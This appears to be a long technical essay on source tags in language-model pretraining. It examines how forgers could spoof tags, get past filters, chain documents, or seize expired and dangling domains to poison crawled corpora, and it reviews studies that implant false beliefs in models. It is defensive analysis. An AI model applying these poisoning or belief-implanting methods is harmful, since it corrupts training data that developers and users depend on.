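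Whichever field a builder picks, the same site should always produce the same tag. Common Crawl's *WARC-Target-URI May Include Non-ASCII Characters* notes that, before June 2024, records could contain raw accented or non-Latin letters instead of the standard encoding in plain letters and digits. A forger can register a name with a Cyrillic letter that looks exactly like a Latin one. A person checking the tags would easily notice the substitution in the encoded form but could miss it in the raw form. Punctuation can also vary. Version 1.0 of the WARC format formally called for angle brackets around the address, according to the Library of Congress' *Sustainability of Digital Formats*, but Josh's record has none.

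### A page that brings its own tag

In-text imitation means writing a string that looks like a source tag inside a page or a prompt. With the plain-text format that Gao and colleagues used, the forger only has to begin the page with two lines, one of them blank. During metadata conditioning, the pipeline adds the true tag above them:

```
URL: forger.example

URL: northlab.example

In our internal tests, the model resisted shutdown whenever it could ...
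```

A careful reader would trust the first tag and ignore the second. A model could learn to do the same, because the true tag always comes first, but few ordinary pages would contain a second tag to learn from. The forged tag is also closer to the claim.

The cooldown makes the problem much worse because the pipeline adds no tag in that stage, so the forger's line comes first. Let $c$ be the developer's tag line and $x$ the forged statement. The model receives the tokens of $c$ followed by those of $x$, which is the same input it would have received earlier in training if the crawler had found $x$ on the developer's site. No amount of training could teach the model to distinguish two identical inputs. The same problem arises with untagged documents mixed in throughout training.

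The forger also benefits from a difference in the training loss. The pipeline leaves its own tags out of the loss, but the forger's line is part of the page, so it trains the model, in a small way, to write the developer's tag.

One way to remove forged tags is to delete lines in the tag's format from every page, but exact matching will miss variants such as "Url :" or "URL = northlab.example", which a model may well treat the same way. Broad matching will damage legitimate pages, because bibliographies and software manuals contain many lines that begin with "URL:". A rarer format would reduce the damage but would offer no protection once forgers learned it.

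### Reserved tokens and separate embeddings

A developer can instead mark tags with reserved tokens, which are entries in the model's vocabulary that ordinary text never produces. The tokenizer turns text into a list of numbers, and the developer reserves one number for the start of a tag and another for the end. The pipeline must treat any typed imitation of these markers as ordinary characters or delete it. After tokenizing the page, it inserts the real markers by number.

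This gives a guarantee that plain text can't give. If $R$ is the set of reserved numbers and $\operatorname{enc}(d)$ is the list of numbers the tokenizer produces for page text $d$, the pipeline can enforce

$$\operatorname{enc}(d)\cap R=\varnothing\quad\text{for every page } d.$$

An engineer can check this on the finished corpus by searching every document's text for the reserved numbers. In the cooldown, a page that opens with the developer's name no longer produces the same input as a tagged page.

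Reserved tokens stop page authors from writing the markers, but they do not stop the model from reacting to a host name typed as ordinary text. Even a model trained without tags does this, as the toxicity test with Wikipedia's address showed. The model's operator must also keep reserved tokens out of users' prompts, which is impossible once the weights are public.

A separate embedding goes further, because it marks every token according to who wrote it. A language model first converts each token $x_i$ into a list of numbers called an embedding, $E(x_i)$. The developer can add a second learned vector that depends on the token's writer:

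$$h_i=E(x_i)+s(k_i),\qquad k_i\in\{\text{pipeline},\text{page}\}.$$

The page's author chooses $x_i$, and the pipeline sets $k_i$. Even if a forger copies a tag perfectly, every token in the copy has the "page" vector. The mark also doesn't depend on the model detecting where a tag starts and ends.

Both ideas come from work on prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in a document the model should only read. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet et al., 2024) separates instructions from data with reserved markers, filters those markers out of the data, and fine-tunes the model to follow only the instructions. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2024) adds a vector for each token's role, much as in the formula above. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) instead rotates the embeddings of data tokens.

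All of this work aims to stop a trained model from obeying certain text in its prompt. A source tag would have to change what a model retains from a document after pretraining, and a model that refuses a document's orders may still absorb its claims. The methods do show that a developer can give a model a signal that typed text doesn't control. Testing whether the model uses that signal when it learns facts would require a pretraining experiment.

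I think reserved tokens are the sensible minimum defense against the forged statement, because they keep it from producing the same input as a real tag and take little work to add. Separate embeddings require changing the model itself, and the two-value version above marks only whether the pipeline wrote a token, so the tag must still supply the site's name.

### Tags that only the developer can compute

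Gao and colleagues' result with random strings suggests a stronger defence against imitation. If tags help just as much when the model can't read them, the developer could keep them secret. A keyed hash is a function that turns a name into a random-looking string using a secret key $K$:

$$t=\operatorname{HMAC}_K(\text{northlab.example}).$$

The same name and key always give the same string, so the model can still group the developer's pages. A forger without the key can't work out what to type. If the string has twelve letters and digits, there are $36^{12}$ possibilities, or about $4.7\times10^{18}$. An unkeyed hash wouldn't protect against forgery, because anyone could compute it from the site's name.

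Keeping the tag secret would protect against imitations in web pages and prompts, including close copies that a filter misses, but not against a forged page that the crawler finds at the developer's actual address.

Keeping the tags secret also takes some care. Leaving them out of the loss helps, because a model trained to predict its tags might print them when asked. If the weights are public, an attacker could also search for strings that have the same effect as a trusted tag, without learning the key. Using a new key for each training run would at least keep a leak from affecting the next model.

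With a keyed tag, the model loses what it could have learned from reading the site's name. Encyclopedias and news articles may mention that northlab.example is the developer's official site, and a readable tag lets the model connect those mentions with the statement. Without a readable tag, the model has to infer whose site it is from the pages under that tag, which may be few. A keyed tag also hides the relation between two of the developer's host names, unless the pipeline hashes the registered or private domain. Users can't ask for an answer in the style of the official site by typing its address, though the developer could offer that through its own software.

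A compromise would be a readable name followed by a keyed code. But the model can't compute the function that generates the code, so it would have to memorise which code goes with which name, and it would see too few examples to do this for rare sites. Used that way, the code offers little that a pair of reserved markers doesn't.

Keyed tags are untested, and this argument rests on a single accuracy result. Gao and colleagues' strings were random but not secret, and nobody in that experiment tried to forge one. Equal scores on general knowledge questions also don't show that a model would connect an unreadable tag with the right organisation. Until somebody tests that, I would use readable names between reserved markers for a tag meant to identify a developer.

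### Documents too long for one sequence

Even a perfect tag doesn't help with text that never receives it. Suppose the developer's statement is part of a 20,000-token report, and the training sequences hold 8,192 tokens, as Gao and colleagues' did. Ordinary software puts the tag at the top of the report and splits the report across three sequences. Only the first sequence contains the tag, so the model trains on the remaining 11,800 or so tokens, 59% of the report, without it.

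A forger can exploit this when a site has a poor reputation and the model has learned to discount its tag. If the forger puts 8,000 words of harmless text before the claim, the claim lands in a later sequence without the tag, and the model learns from it as it would from text with no known source. Starting every sequence with a new document, as Gao and colleagues did, prevents this only by discarding text, and long official reports would lose the most.

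Repeating the tag before each piece, as Fan and colleagues did, is a better solution. A ten-token tag takes up about 0.12% of an 8,192-token sequence. The pipeline has to store the tag with the document until after it cuts the text, because a later program can't identify a piece's source from its tokens alone.

If the model can attend across document boundaries, an untagged piece that follows a page from northlab.example can draw on that page's tag. For provenance, such attention should stay off, at least wherever tagged and untagged text share a sequence. A developer who looked only at accuracy might leave it on, because the effect on test scores would be small. When Gao and colleagues allowed attention between documents, accuracy fell from 55.7% to 55.0% for their standard model, but only from 56.7% to 56.6% for the model trained with tags.

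## Testing whether the model gives tagged claims different weight

Even if every page has the correct tag, in a form no forger can copy, the tags help with provenance only if a model learns less from a claim under a doubtful tag than from the same claim under a good one. Otherwise, the forged statement about shutdown, correctly tagged forger.example, will change the model's later answers as much as it would have under northlab.example.

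### A test in two stages

Gao and colleagues' steering tests don't settle whether the model gives tagged claims different weight, because the tag was in the model's context when it answered. Someone who asks a chatbot about shutdown doesn't type a tag, so a test has to measure what the model learned from training.

The first stage of such a test gives the tags a track record. Claims under one tag agree with the rest of the training text, and claims under another tag conflict with it. In the second stage, the model trains on new claims under each tag, with nothing else in the text to show which are true. The experimenter then asks about the new claims without mentioning a tag. Let $A(t)$ be the share of answers that agree with the claims trained under tag $t$, and write $t_+$ for the tag with the good record, $t_-$ for the one with the bad record and $t_0$ for a tag the model has never met.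 Then

$$A(t_+)-A(t_-)=\bigl[A(t_+)-A(t_0)\bigr]+\bigl[A(t_0)-A(t_-)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the weight a claim gains when its source has a good record, and the second is the weight it loses when its source has a bad one. The second bracket protects against a forger who publishes on a site known for hoaxes. If the forger registers a new domain instead, that domain has no record, so only the first bracket gives the developer's own statement more weight than the forgery.

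### Random tags with a track record

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They took Pythia-2.8B, an open pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters, and trained it further on short artificial sentences about 4,000 famous people.

Each person had a random string as an alias. A "definition" linked the alias to the person, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" is the alias. Both strings are meaningless, so the model had no associations with them from pretraining. Separate training examples contained questions and answers about the person under the alias, such as "Q: What did xyz do? A: Queen". The model had to combine a definition in one document with questions in others.

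| Stage and tag | Share of people | Definition | Questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, reliable tag | 25% | Fits the answers | Yes |
| 1, unreliable tag | 25% | Contradicts the answers | Yes |
| 2, reliable tag | 8% | Fits the answers | No |
| 2, unreliable tag | 8% | Fits the answers | No |
| 2, never-seen tag | 8% | Fits the answers | No |

The other 26% of the people served as baselines. In the second stage every definition was correct, including those under the unreliable tag, so the score measures how much the model used each definition. Because the second stage had no training questions, nothing in it rewarded the model for preferring one tag.

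The model nevertheless answered more questions correctly about people introduced with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as small but significant. They repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds, drawing new aliases, new tags and a new division of the people each time, so a lucky choice of strings can't explain the gap. The training loss on the definitions was practically identical for both tags. The model had learned to reproduce both sets equally well, but it made more use of the reliably tagged definitions when answering questions.

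The model gave less weight to claims whose tag had a bad record, but it did not ignore them entirely. In the first stage, it answered questions about people with wrong definitions slightly less accurately than questions about people with no definition, even though the training questions contradicted the wrong definitions.

On the direct question "What is the name of xyz?", the gap between the reliable and unreliable tags widened, but the never-seen tag outperformed both, so the first bracket in the formula was negative. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain this. When they merged the two stages into one training run, the reliable tag outperformed the never-seen tag.

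Pretraining also mixes all the data into one run, so the merged version may be the better guide, but it is harder to interpret because the two sets of data can affect each other. If the two-stage result held for web pages, a forger could register northlab-official.example, a domain with no record, and the model would absorb the forged claim at least as well as the developer's real one.

### How far the effect extends

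In Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, since the task depends on facts that smaller models may not know. They also found the effect in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and in the larger GPT-Neo models. On a harder set of questions about books and films, only the largest GPT-Neo model showed it. Results for T5-3B, which has a different design, were unclear.

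The effect can appear without pretraining on ordinary text. A tiny model trained from scratch on a number puzzle showed a weak version over 50 seeds, and an image classifier showed it for tags drawn as patterns of pixels. In the image experiment, the effect needed at least 50 definitions and grew as Krasheninnikov and colleagues added more. That threshold is weak evidence about web text, but a site with thirty pages in the corpus may have too few for the effect to appear.

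The tag's record also has to be checkable against other text. In the first stage, five training questions per person provided that check. News reports and encyclopedias might provide it for a developer's statements about release dates or prices. Few outside pages can confirm what happened in the developer's internal tests, so any weight the tag gives those claims has to come from its record on other subjects.

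Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for the cause in the gradients, the adjustments that each training example would make to the model. After the first stage, but before the model had trained on any second-stage definition, they compared the adjustment from a definition with the adjustments from its questions. The two were more closely aligned under the reliable tag, so learning such a definition also moved the model towards the right answers. The cause of this alignment remains unclear. The effect weakened as they put more examples into each training step and effectively vanished when one step covered the whole dataset, but accuracy fell everywhere in those runs, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

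They also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity while it answered a question, to see whether the activity revealed which tag had introduced the alias. With the standard word order, the classifier failed. The tag seems to have affected how the model learned the fact without leaving a label that the model consults later. If so, an auditor can't expect the model to report which site a claim came from. (When the alias came before the tag, the classifier succeeded, so this depends on the format.)

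The main effect also depended on word order. It was clearest when the person's name came last, after both the tag and the alias. When the tag followed the name, the effect disappeared on direct questions about who the alias stood for. MeCo puts the address before the text for accuracy, and this result is another reason to do so.

These results come from a small model, old by current standards, and from sentences that look nothing like web pages. Krasheninnikov and colleagues list the toy data among their main limitations. They established that ordinary training can produce a source-dependent difference in learning, but not how large that difference would be for real web addresses.

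### False claims under the good tag

So far, every first-stage claim under the reliable tag was true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then weakened the link. They made a share $\alpha$ of the definitions under the reliable tag correct and the rest wrong, and they made the same share $\alpha$ of the definitions under the unreliable tag wrong and the rest correct. For an ideal reader with no other evidence, the odds that a definition under the reliable tag is true are

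$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},$$

which gives 19 to 1 at $\alpha=0.95$, 9 to 1 at $\alpha=0.9$ and even odds at $\alpha=0.5$. Going from 5 false claims in a hundred to 10 more than halves the odds.

The model's behaviour followed the same pattern. The gap between the tags narrowed as $\alpha$ fell, and at $\alpha=0.5$ the model treated them the same. This suggests that if enough false pages got the tag northlab.example, the model would learn to give that tag no special weight. The forgeries would then lose their advantage, and so would the developer's genuine statements. An attacker might even want that outcome, since discrediting the tag with a flood of nonsense could be more useful to them than planting one believable lie.

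At $\alpha=0.95$, however, the model internalised the few false definitions under the reliable tag more than the true definitions under the unreliable tag, even though the training data also contained questions and answers that contradicted the false definitions. In the running case, the first forged page to carry the developer's tag would get nearly the full benefit of the tag's record, and correct reports on a poorly regarded site might not outweigh that page.

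Two features of the experiment limit how far its result applies here. Krasheninnikov and colleagues changed both tags together, so the gap closed partly because the unreliable tag became more reliable. The model could also learn that a definition was false only because the training questions revealed it. A forged claim that no other page contradicts would therefore not reduce the weight the model gives the tag, however many people it misled. In addition, $\alpha$ is the share of claims that are true, whereas tag precision is the share of pages by the right author, so a developer can lower $\alpha$ without any forgery.

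### Storing a fact and believing it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that a tag had a much larger effect, but on a different quantity, the amount of information a model stores. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies, which gave details such as each person's birth date and employer, and calculated how many bits of this information a model had stored. Models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one when it appeared 100 times.

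Allen-Zhu and Li then added junk to the useful biographies until it made up seven of every eight training tokens. At 100 appearances per useful fact, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. When they put one special token in front of every useful text, it fell by only a factor of 2. For a model of 100 million parameters, that means roughly 50 million bits of useful knowledge instead of 5 million. Nothing in the training data explained that the token marked useful text. They compare the token to writing wikipedia.org at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph.

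Repetition reduced the loss even without the token:

| Appearances of each useful fact | Loss of capacity from junk, no token |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20 times |
| 300 | 3 times |
| 600 | 1.5 times |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times |

So a tag should help most with facts that appear fairly rarely, and a developer's statement about its own model is probably one of them.

As Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out, usefulness in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment depended on how often documents about a subject appeared, whereas in their own it depended on whether a definition agreed with other data. Useful data in Allen-Zhu and Li's sense therefore need not be true. Their model used the token to allocate its limited memory, and because no text contradicted another, it never had to resolve a conflict between sources. If a forger published the same false statement on a hundred pages of one site, that would be the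 kind of data the token helped the model store.

A model may also store a claim without treating it as true. It could recall that forger.example published a statement about shutdown and still answer from the developer's version. The developer wants this outcome, but an experiment that measures only recall would count it as a failure of the tag. The biographies therefore support tagging as a way to save capacity in small models and clean data from 2024, but they don't show whether tags affect how much a model trusts a claim.

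### Warning labels in a larger model

Evidence from a larger model suggests the opposite. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, which was already post-trained. For each fact, they had another model write 40,000 documents that treated it as true, each about 500 tokens long, for a total of 20 million tokens. They then trained Llama on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

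Slocum and colleagues chose 24 false facts, ranging from believable events, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join the BRICS group of countries, to absurdities, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Their summary for general readers on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog illustrates the milder technical falsehoods with the claim that children dream in black and white. The implanted facts often survived hostile questioning and affected estimates on loosely related subjects, though the absurd ones held up less well.

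An appendix tests source credibility directly. Slocum and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's model, rewrite the finished documents in four ways while changing as little else as possible:

| Change to the documents | Effect on belief in the false fact |
|---|---|
| Real, well-known people and institutions | None |
| Invented but believable ones | None |
| No affiliations or marks of credibility | None |
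| Everyday words in place of technical language | Lower on some tests |

The drop in the last row is hard to interpret because the rewriting also made the documents more generic. The drop was largest on a test where the model picks which of two long technical descriptions is true. Overall, who seemed to be speaking mattered much less than whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the false fact plainly.

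They also labelled the documents as false. One version opened every document with a sentence saying that somebody had put it into the training data to make models believe something untrue. Another added a list of exactly which parts were wrong. Both versions weakened the model's belief in the absurd facts but had little or no effect on its belief in the plausible ones. The model readily spotted the warning when asked directly whether such a document was trustworthy, but it didn't apply that judgement while learning.

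A forged claim that a model resisted shutdown in private tests counts as plausible, since nothing in earlier text rules it out. If a plain English warning doesn't stop a model from absorbing such a claim, the meaning of a bare domain name seems unlikely to do better.

Slocum and colleagues found one kind of label that did work. They trained the model on conversations in which an instruction called the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer held the false beliefs. They suggest that the training changed a role the model was playing and didn't affect its normal answers. When they put the same instruction at the top of plain documents, it fully prevented belief only in the absurd facts.

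A source tag might work a little like a role, because a tag-trained model learns to continue text in the manner of each site. The model might then use a site's claims only when that site's tag is present. This would keep forger.example's claims out of ordinary answers, but it would be no use if it also kept out the developer's true statements, which are tagged northlab.example. There is some evidence that claims learned with a tag still affect answers without it. In their standard method, Slocum and colleagues began every synthetic document with the same short marker and left it out of the loss, as MeCo does with addresses. Without the marker, the model still gave the false answer when asked about the subject, and only raised the subject less often in unrelated conversations.

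### How the two results can both hold

These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the first experiment, the tags had no meaning of their own, but the training questions taught the model that relying on the good tag would improve its predictions. In the second, the cues were words with an ordinary meaning, and nothing in the experiment taught the model that relying on them would help. Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw something similar when they skipped their first stage and used "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model did better with the "is" statements when asked for the person's name, but not when asked about attributes such as the country where the person lived.

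The amount of text per claim also differs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on one sentence for each new claim, repeated over ten passes through the data, while Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 different documents per claim. In a separate test, Slocum and colleagues found that belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and was already high at 10,000 for the more plausible facts. If a warning halved the effect of each document, and this were equivalent to halving the number of documents, the model would have learned as much as from 20,000 unmarked documents, which is still more than belief usually required. A warning could even cut the effect to a quarter, equivalent to 10,000 documents, without showing up clearly in the result.

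This calculation of what the experiment could have missed has a weakness. Some of the tests were sensitive enough to detect the switch to everyday language, yet they showed no difference between famous institutions and no institution. Still, a modest discount per page could matter to a forger with one page, who is in a very different position from an experimenter with 40,000.

### The dispute over pretraining

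A forum argument in 2026 depended on which of these experiments is better evidence about pretraining. The post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* objected to the kind of synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues had used to improve a model's behaviour. It argued that a capable model would recognise such documents as fabricated, since nothing else in the corpus refers to them, and might grow to distrust the people who wrote them. The post cited Krasheninnikov and colleagues for the claim that models treat documents differently according to quality.

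A commenter replied that this evidence was slightly out of date, because Slocum and colleagues had found that the source of a document made little or no difference. The commenter also recommended telling the model openly that the stories are synthetic, and doubted that this would weaken their effect. The post's author agreed with that suggestion but not with the rebuttal, and answered with the amounts of data involved:

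| Work | Training data, by the post author's count |
|---|---|
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | About 2 million tokens |
| Slocum and colleagues | 20 million tokens |
| Pretraining on synthetic documents about AI | 11 billion tokens |

The last figure is 550 times the one above it. Tice and colleagues' main runs added about five billion tokens each, which would still be 250 times the smaller figure. The author also noted that Llama represented absurd implanted facts differently from real knowledge, and guessed that larger models, with a firmer picture of the world, might come to treat synthetic documents that way too. Another participant doubted that a model would be aware enough of its situation during pretraining for any of this to happen, or would later single out these documents from all the other synthetic text in its training data.

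The evidence is weak, as the author conceded. The gap in scale is a good reason not to treat the 2025 result as settled for pretraining, but it isn't evidence for the 2024 result. More data could help a model learn which sources are reliable, or it could hide any difference through repetition. Slocum and colleagues did test model size, up to 72 billion parameters, and belief in the implanted facts stayed level or rose as models grew. This is some evidence against the hope that bigger models will discount doubtful documents unprompted.

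Total tokens may also be the wrong measure for source tags. The number of documents the model has seen under a tag and the number that make the particular claim matter more. A large site has many documents under its tag, but a forged page may make its claim only once. Neither experiment covered that combination, and neither used web addresses attached throughout pretraining.

### A version of the test for pretraining

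A developer could test real source tags by building on both designs. The first stage is to pretrain a model with tags, or take one already pretrained that way, so that it has seen text from which it could learn how reliable sources such as encyclopedias and joke sites are. The second stage adds documents about invented companies and their invented models, so that no other text can help the model answer questions about them. Each document should appear with identical wording under a well-regarded domain in one run, a poorly regarded one in another and an unknown one in a third. Any difference in the answers then comes from the tag, apart from the usual variation between runs, which several seeds per condition would reveal.

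The number of documents per claim should vary, perhaps from 1 to 10,000. The useful result is then the number needed before the model gives the claimed answer half the time. Call it $N_{50}(t)$ for tag $t$. The ratio

$$\frac{N_{50}(t_-)}{N_{50}(t_+)}$$

shows how much more text a forger must publish under the bad tag than under the good one. If the figures were 300 and 100, the bad tag would triple the forger's work. A ratio near 1 would mean that the model ignores the tag when it learns. This measure avoids the trouble with a test at 40,000 documents, where both tags may already have reached the ceiling.

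The questions should come after the cooldown, without a tag, and should test both whether the model treats the claim as true ("Does the model accept being shut down?") and whether it attributes the claim to the right source ("What has the company said about shutdown?"). A model might pass the first test and still attribute the forger's words to the company, an error that provenance is supposed to prevent.

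The second stage alone takes relatively little compute. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran one seed of the original two-stage experiment in about six hours on a single graphics processor. A developer that already has a tag-trained model would need more compute than that, for longer documents and a larger model, but far less than pretraining again would take.

### Sources shown in the prompt

Showing a finished model two labelled documents and seeing which one it follows tests how the model uses labels in a prompt, not how it learns from them, though this test would be even easier to run. With the label and the claim both in the prompt, the model can compare them before answering, whereas during training the label can only affect the size and direction of the update.

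Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, measured reading with invented agencies, crimes and disasters, so that no model could know the answers already. They generated documents in the style of various sites, labelled each one with a web address, and instructed the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table gives the error rates, in percent, when the bad source was a piece of fan fiction:

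| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction is the only source, and the model should decline to answer | 99.8 | 71.3 | 96.7 | 99.8 |
| Fan fiction contradicts *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | 24.3 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| The model summarises both and should leave the fan fiction out | 29.5 | 6.7 | 33.5 | 48.7 |

The second row shows that these models could prefer a good source when it conflicted with a bad one, but they repeated whatever the bad source contained when there was no conflict. When Ahdritz and Kleiman asked, all of the models correctly identified the better sources. Gemini's reasoning sometimes included a warning against the fan fiction, yet its summary still included the fan fiction's claim. If someone forged a statement on a subject that the developer has never addressed, nothing would contradict it, as in the first row.

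Style probably explains part of the result in the second row. When Ahdritz and Kleiman paired real Reuters articles with articles from unreliable sites written in a similar style, GPT-4o's error rate was 28.8%, compared with an average of 20.3% on the synthetic pairs. Gemini's was 24.0%, compared with 9.3%. A forger who copies the developer's house style would remove the same stylistic cue. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

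In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured how much a named source influences a model's answer. They gave small reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)," and recorded the change in the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that the model picks the suggested answer. For Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, a hint from a dog raised the log-odds by at least 2 on average. An increase of 2 raises the chance of picking an answer from 50% to 88%.

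They then told these two models how accurate the source was. If a source picks the right answer out of four with probability $r$ and otherwise picks a wrong one at random, Bayes' rule gives a shift of

$$\log\frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

A source that is right 25% of the time is guessing, so its hint should not shift the log-odds of the hinted answer. The shift should rise by 5.89 as the source's declared accuracy goes from 5% to 95%, but it rose by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models moved towards the hint even when Guo and colleagues declared the source to be always wrong. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the log-odds by about 0.44, enough to raise a 50% probability to 61%. Warnings attached to a quoted web passage reduced its influence but did not eliminate it.

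Developers can directly train a model to weigh claims in its prompt by their tags, which is one advantage over having it learn the claims from training data. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put their definitions in the same prompt as the questions, the model learned to use the definitions under the reliable tag and ignore the others. Ahdritz and Kleiman suspect that today's models judge sources badly partly because they were pretrained on text without metadata, and suggest that pretraining with web addresses might help.

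That remedy may not address the cause that Guo and colleagues propose. They rewarded a small artificial model for following hints from both a useful source and a worthless one, and it learned to follow both. If post-training similarly rewards real assistants for agreeing with the user, the habit forms after pretraining, and a model that had learned to weigh its sources could still repeat a forged statement that somebody pastes into the conversation.

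## False pages at a trusted address that has changed hands

If someone else controlled northlab.example when the crawler fetched a page, an accurate source tag can still attribute a forged page to the developer. Reserved tokens and secret codes do not prevent this.

### How an address ends up in other hands

A domain name is leased, and if the holder stops paying, the registry eventually releases it for anyone to register. The new holder controls every host name and path under the domain, and other sites' old links still lead there. Re-registration leaves a fairly clear trace because the registration record shows a new creation date.

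An organisation can also lose control of a single host name while keeping its domain. Suppose the developer rents cloud space for demo.northlab.example and later cancels it, but forgets to delete the entry in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory a crawler uses to find the machine for a host name. Engineers call this leftover entry a dangling record. On its security blog, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains that any customer can claim the names of some services after the previous customer gives them up, so a dangling record may lead to a stranger's content. An attacker who takes over a subdomain this way controls that one host name and every path under it. The domain registration and the DNS entry don't change, so the signs are indirect, such as a host that stops responding for months and then serves unrelated content.

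An attacker who breaks into a server can put pages on a site that otherwise works normally. The *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) points out that hacked websites involve abuse of the hosting but not necessarily of the DNS. Evidence of the break-in is in the server's logs and files, which a crawler never collects.

| Route | What the attacker controls | Registration record | DNS entry | Possible sign in a crawl archive |
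|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domain | The whole domain | New creation date | Usually lapses, then returns | A gap, then new content |
| Abandoned subdomain | One host name | No change | No change | A gap, then new content |
| Server break-in | Some or all pages on the server | No change | No change | New pages beside the old ones |

Attackers have other routes, such as taking over a domain through the registrar, the company that manages its registration. They can then redirect the whole domain without waiting for it to expire. *Domijn* (2026) models the risk of such takeovers.

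### Split-view poisoning

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how cheaply somebody could use expired domains to poison a training set. They studied image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, usually with captions, so anyone training on one has to download the pictures. Those pictures may differ from the ones the curator saw, and Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this split-view poisoning.

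They examined ten datasets and later added three newer ones. They counted a domain as expired if lookups from two data centres, in both May and August 2022, all returned no DNS record. They counted an expired domain as buyable if a registrar offered it for sale, excluding names that speculators already held. The table covers six of the datasets, and its last column gives minimum figures.

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
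|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

At 2023 prices, $60 spent on expired domains would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

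Such small shares can be enough to change how a model classifies an image. Carlini and colleagues trained an image-text model on their own altered copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the data. The model put the targeted picture in the attacker's chosen category in 60% of cases. They also bought six expired domains per dataset and logged requests for six months. They counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned, though they returned only error messages.

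They looked for signs that somebody had already done this and found none. In CC-3M, one domain had a new owner and different images, but the owner was a speculator showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, more than four million domains hosted at least one changed image. They could inspect only a few thousand of these by hand, so they could have missed a small attack.

Their proposed defence is for the curator to publish a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of each image, so that the downloader can discard anything that doesn't match. This stops split-view poisoning completely, but it also throws away harmless changes. Of the 2.9 million CC-3M images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals, since resizing a picture is enough to change its hash. A looser fingerprint would keep more of them, but an attacker could design an image to pass it. (For edits timed to Wikipedia snapshots,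 a separate attack, they propose random or delayed snapshots.)

The conference reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues answered that the checks were missing from every large dataset released in the past decade, including three that appeared after they had published the attack. Six datasets have since added hashes. The maintainers of LAION-400M made them optional because many users would rather have the extra data than the protection.

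### Why an archived crawl is different

Text corpora usually contain the text itself, so buying a domain today can't change what a crawler archived last year. But when the crawler returns, it will archive whatever the new owner has put there.

Suppose the developer once ran a side project at northlab-evals.example, where it published tests of its own models. The dates are invented.

| Date | Event | Who controls the address |
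|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2021 | The developer registers the domain | Developer |
| 10 February 2025 | Crawl A fetches a genuine report on shutdown tests | Developer |
| 3 March 2025 | The registration expires, and nobody renews it | Uncertain |
| 20 May 2025 | The forger registers the released name | Forger |
| 15 July 2025 | Crawl B fetches a false report from the same address | Forger |

Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026), in *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, call a period of continuous control by one party a DNS ownership epoch. If the developer's epoch began at time $r$ and ended at time $e$, the tag is evidence that the developer controlled the address only for pages with a fetch time $t$ such that

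$$r\le t<e.$$

The crawl record supplies $t$ but not $r$ or $e$. Both pages get the tag northlab-evals.example, although only crawl A satisfies the condition.

What a model learns then depends on how its trainer gets the corpus. Training on the text from crawl A gives the model the genuine report, whatever happens to the domain later. If the trainer takes only the addresses from crawl A and downloads the pages in July, the model gets the false report, as in split-view poisoning, but a hash from February would expose the switch. A hash can't reveal the forgery in the text from crawl B, because the crawler calculated it from the forged page.

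A developer also cannot simply reject every difference between crawl A and crawl B, since websites change all the time. Carlini and colleagues note that Common Crawl has no trusted "golden" snapshot and no curator who could spot malicious edits. They suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. This works better for pictures of common objects than for a developer's statement, which starts out on one site.

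Many corpora also combine snapshots from several years, so text from before and after the address changed hands ends up under one tag. If the old site contributed thirty accurate pages and the forger adds one false page, 97% of the pages under the tag are accurate. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model absorbed false claims under its reliable tag even when 95% of that tag's claims were true.

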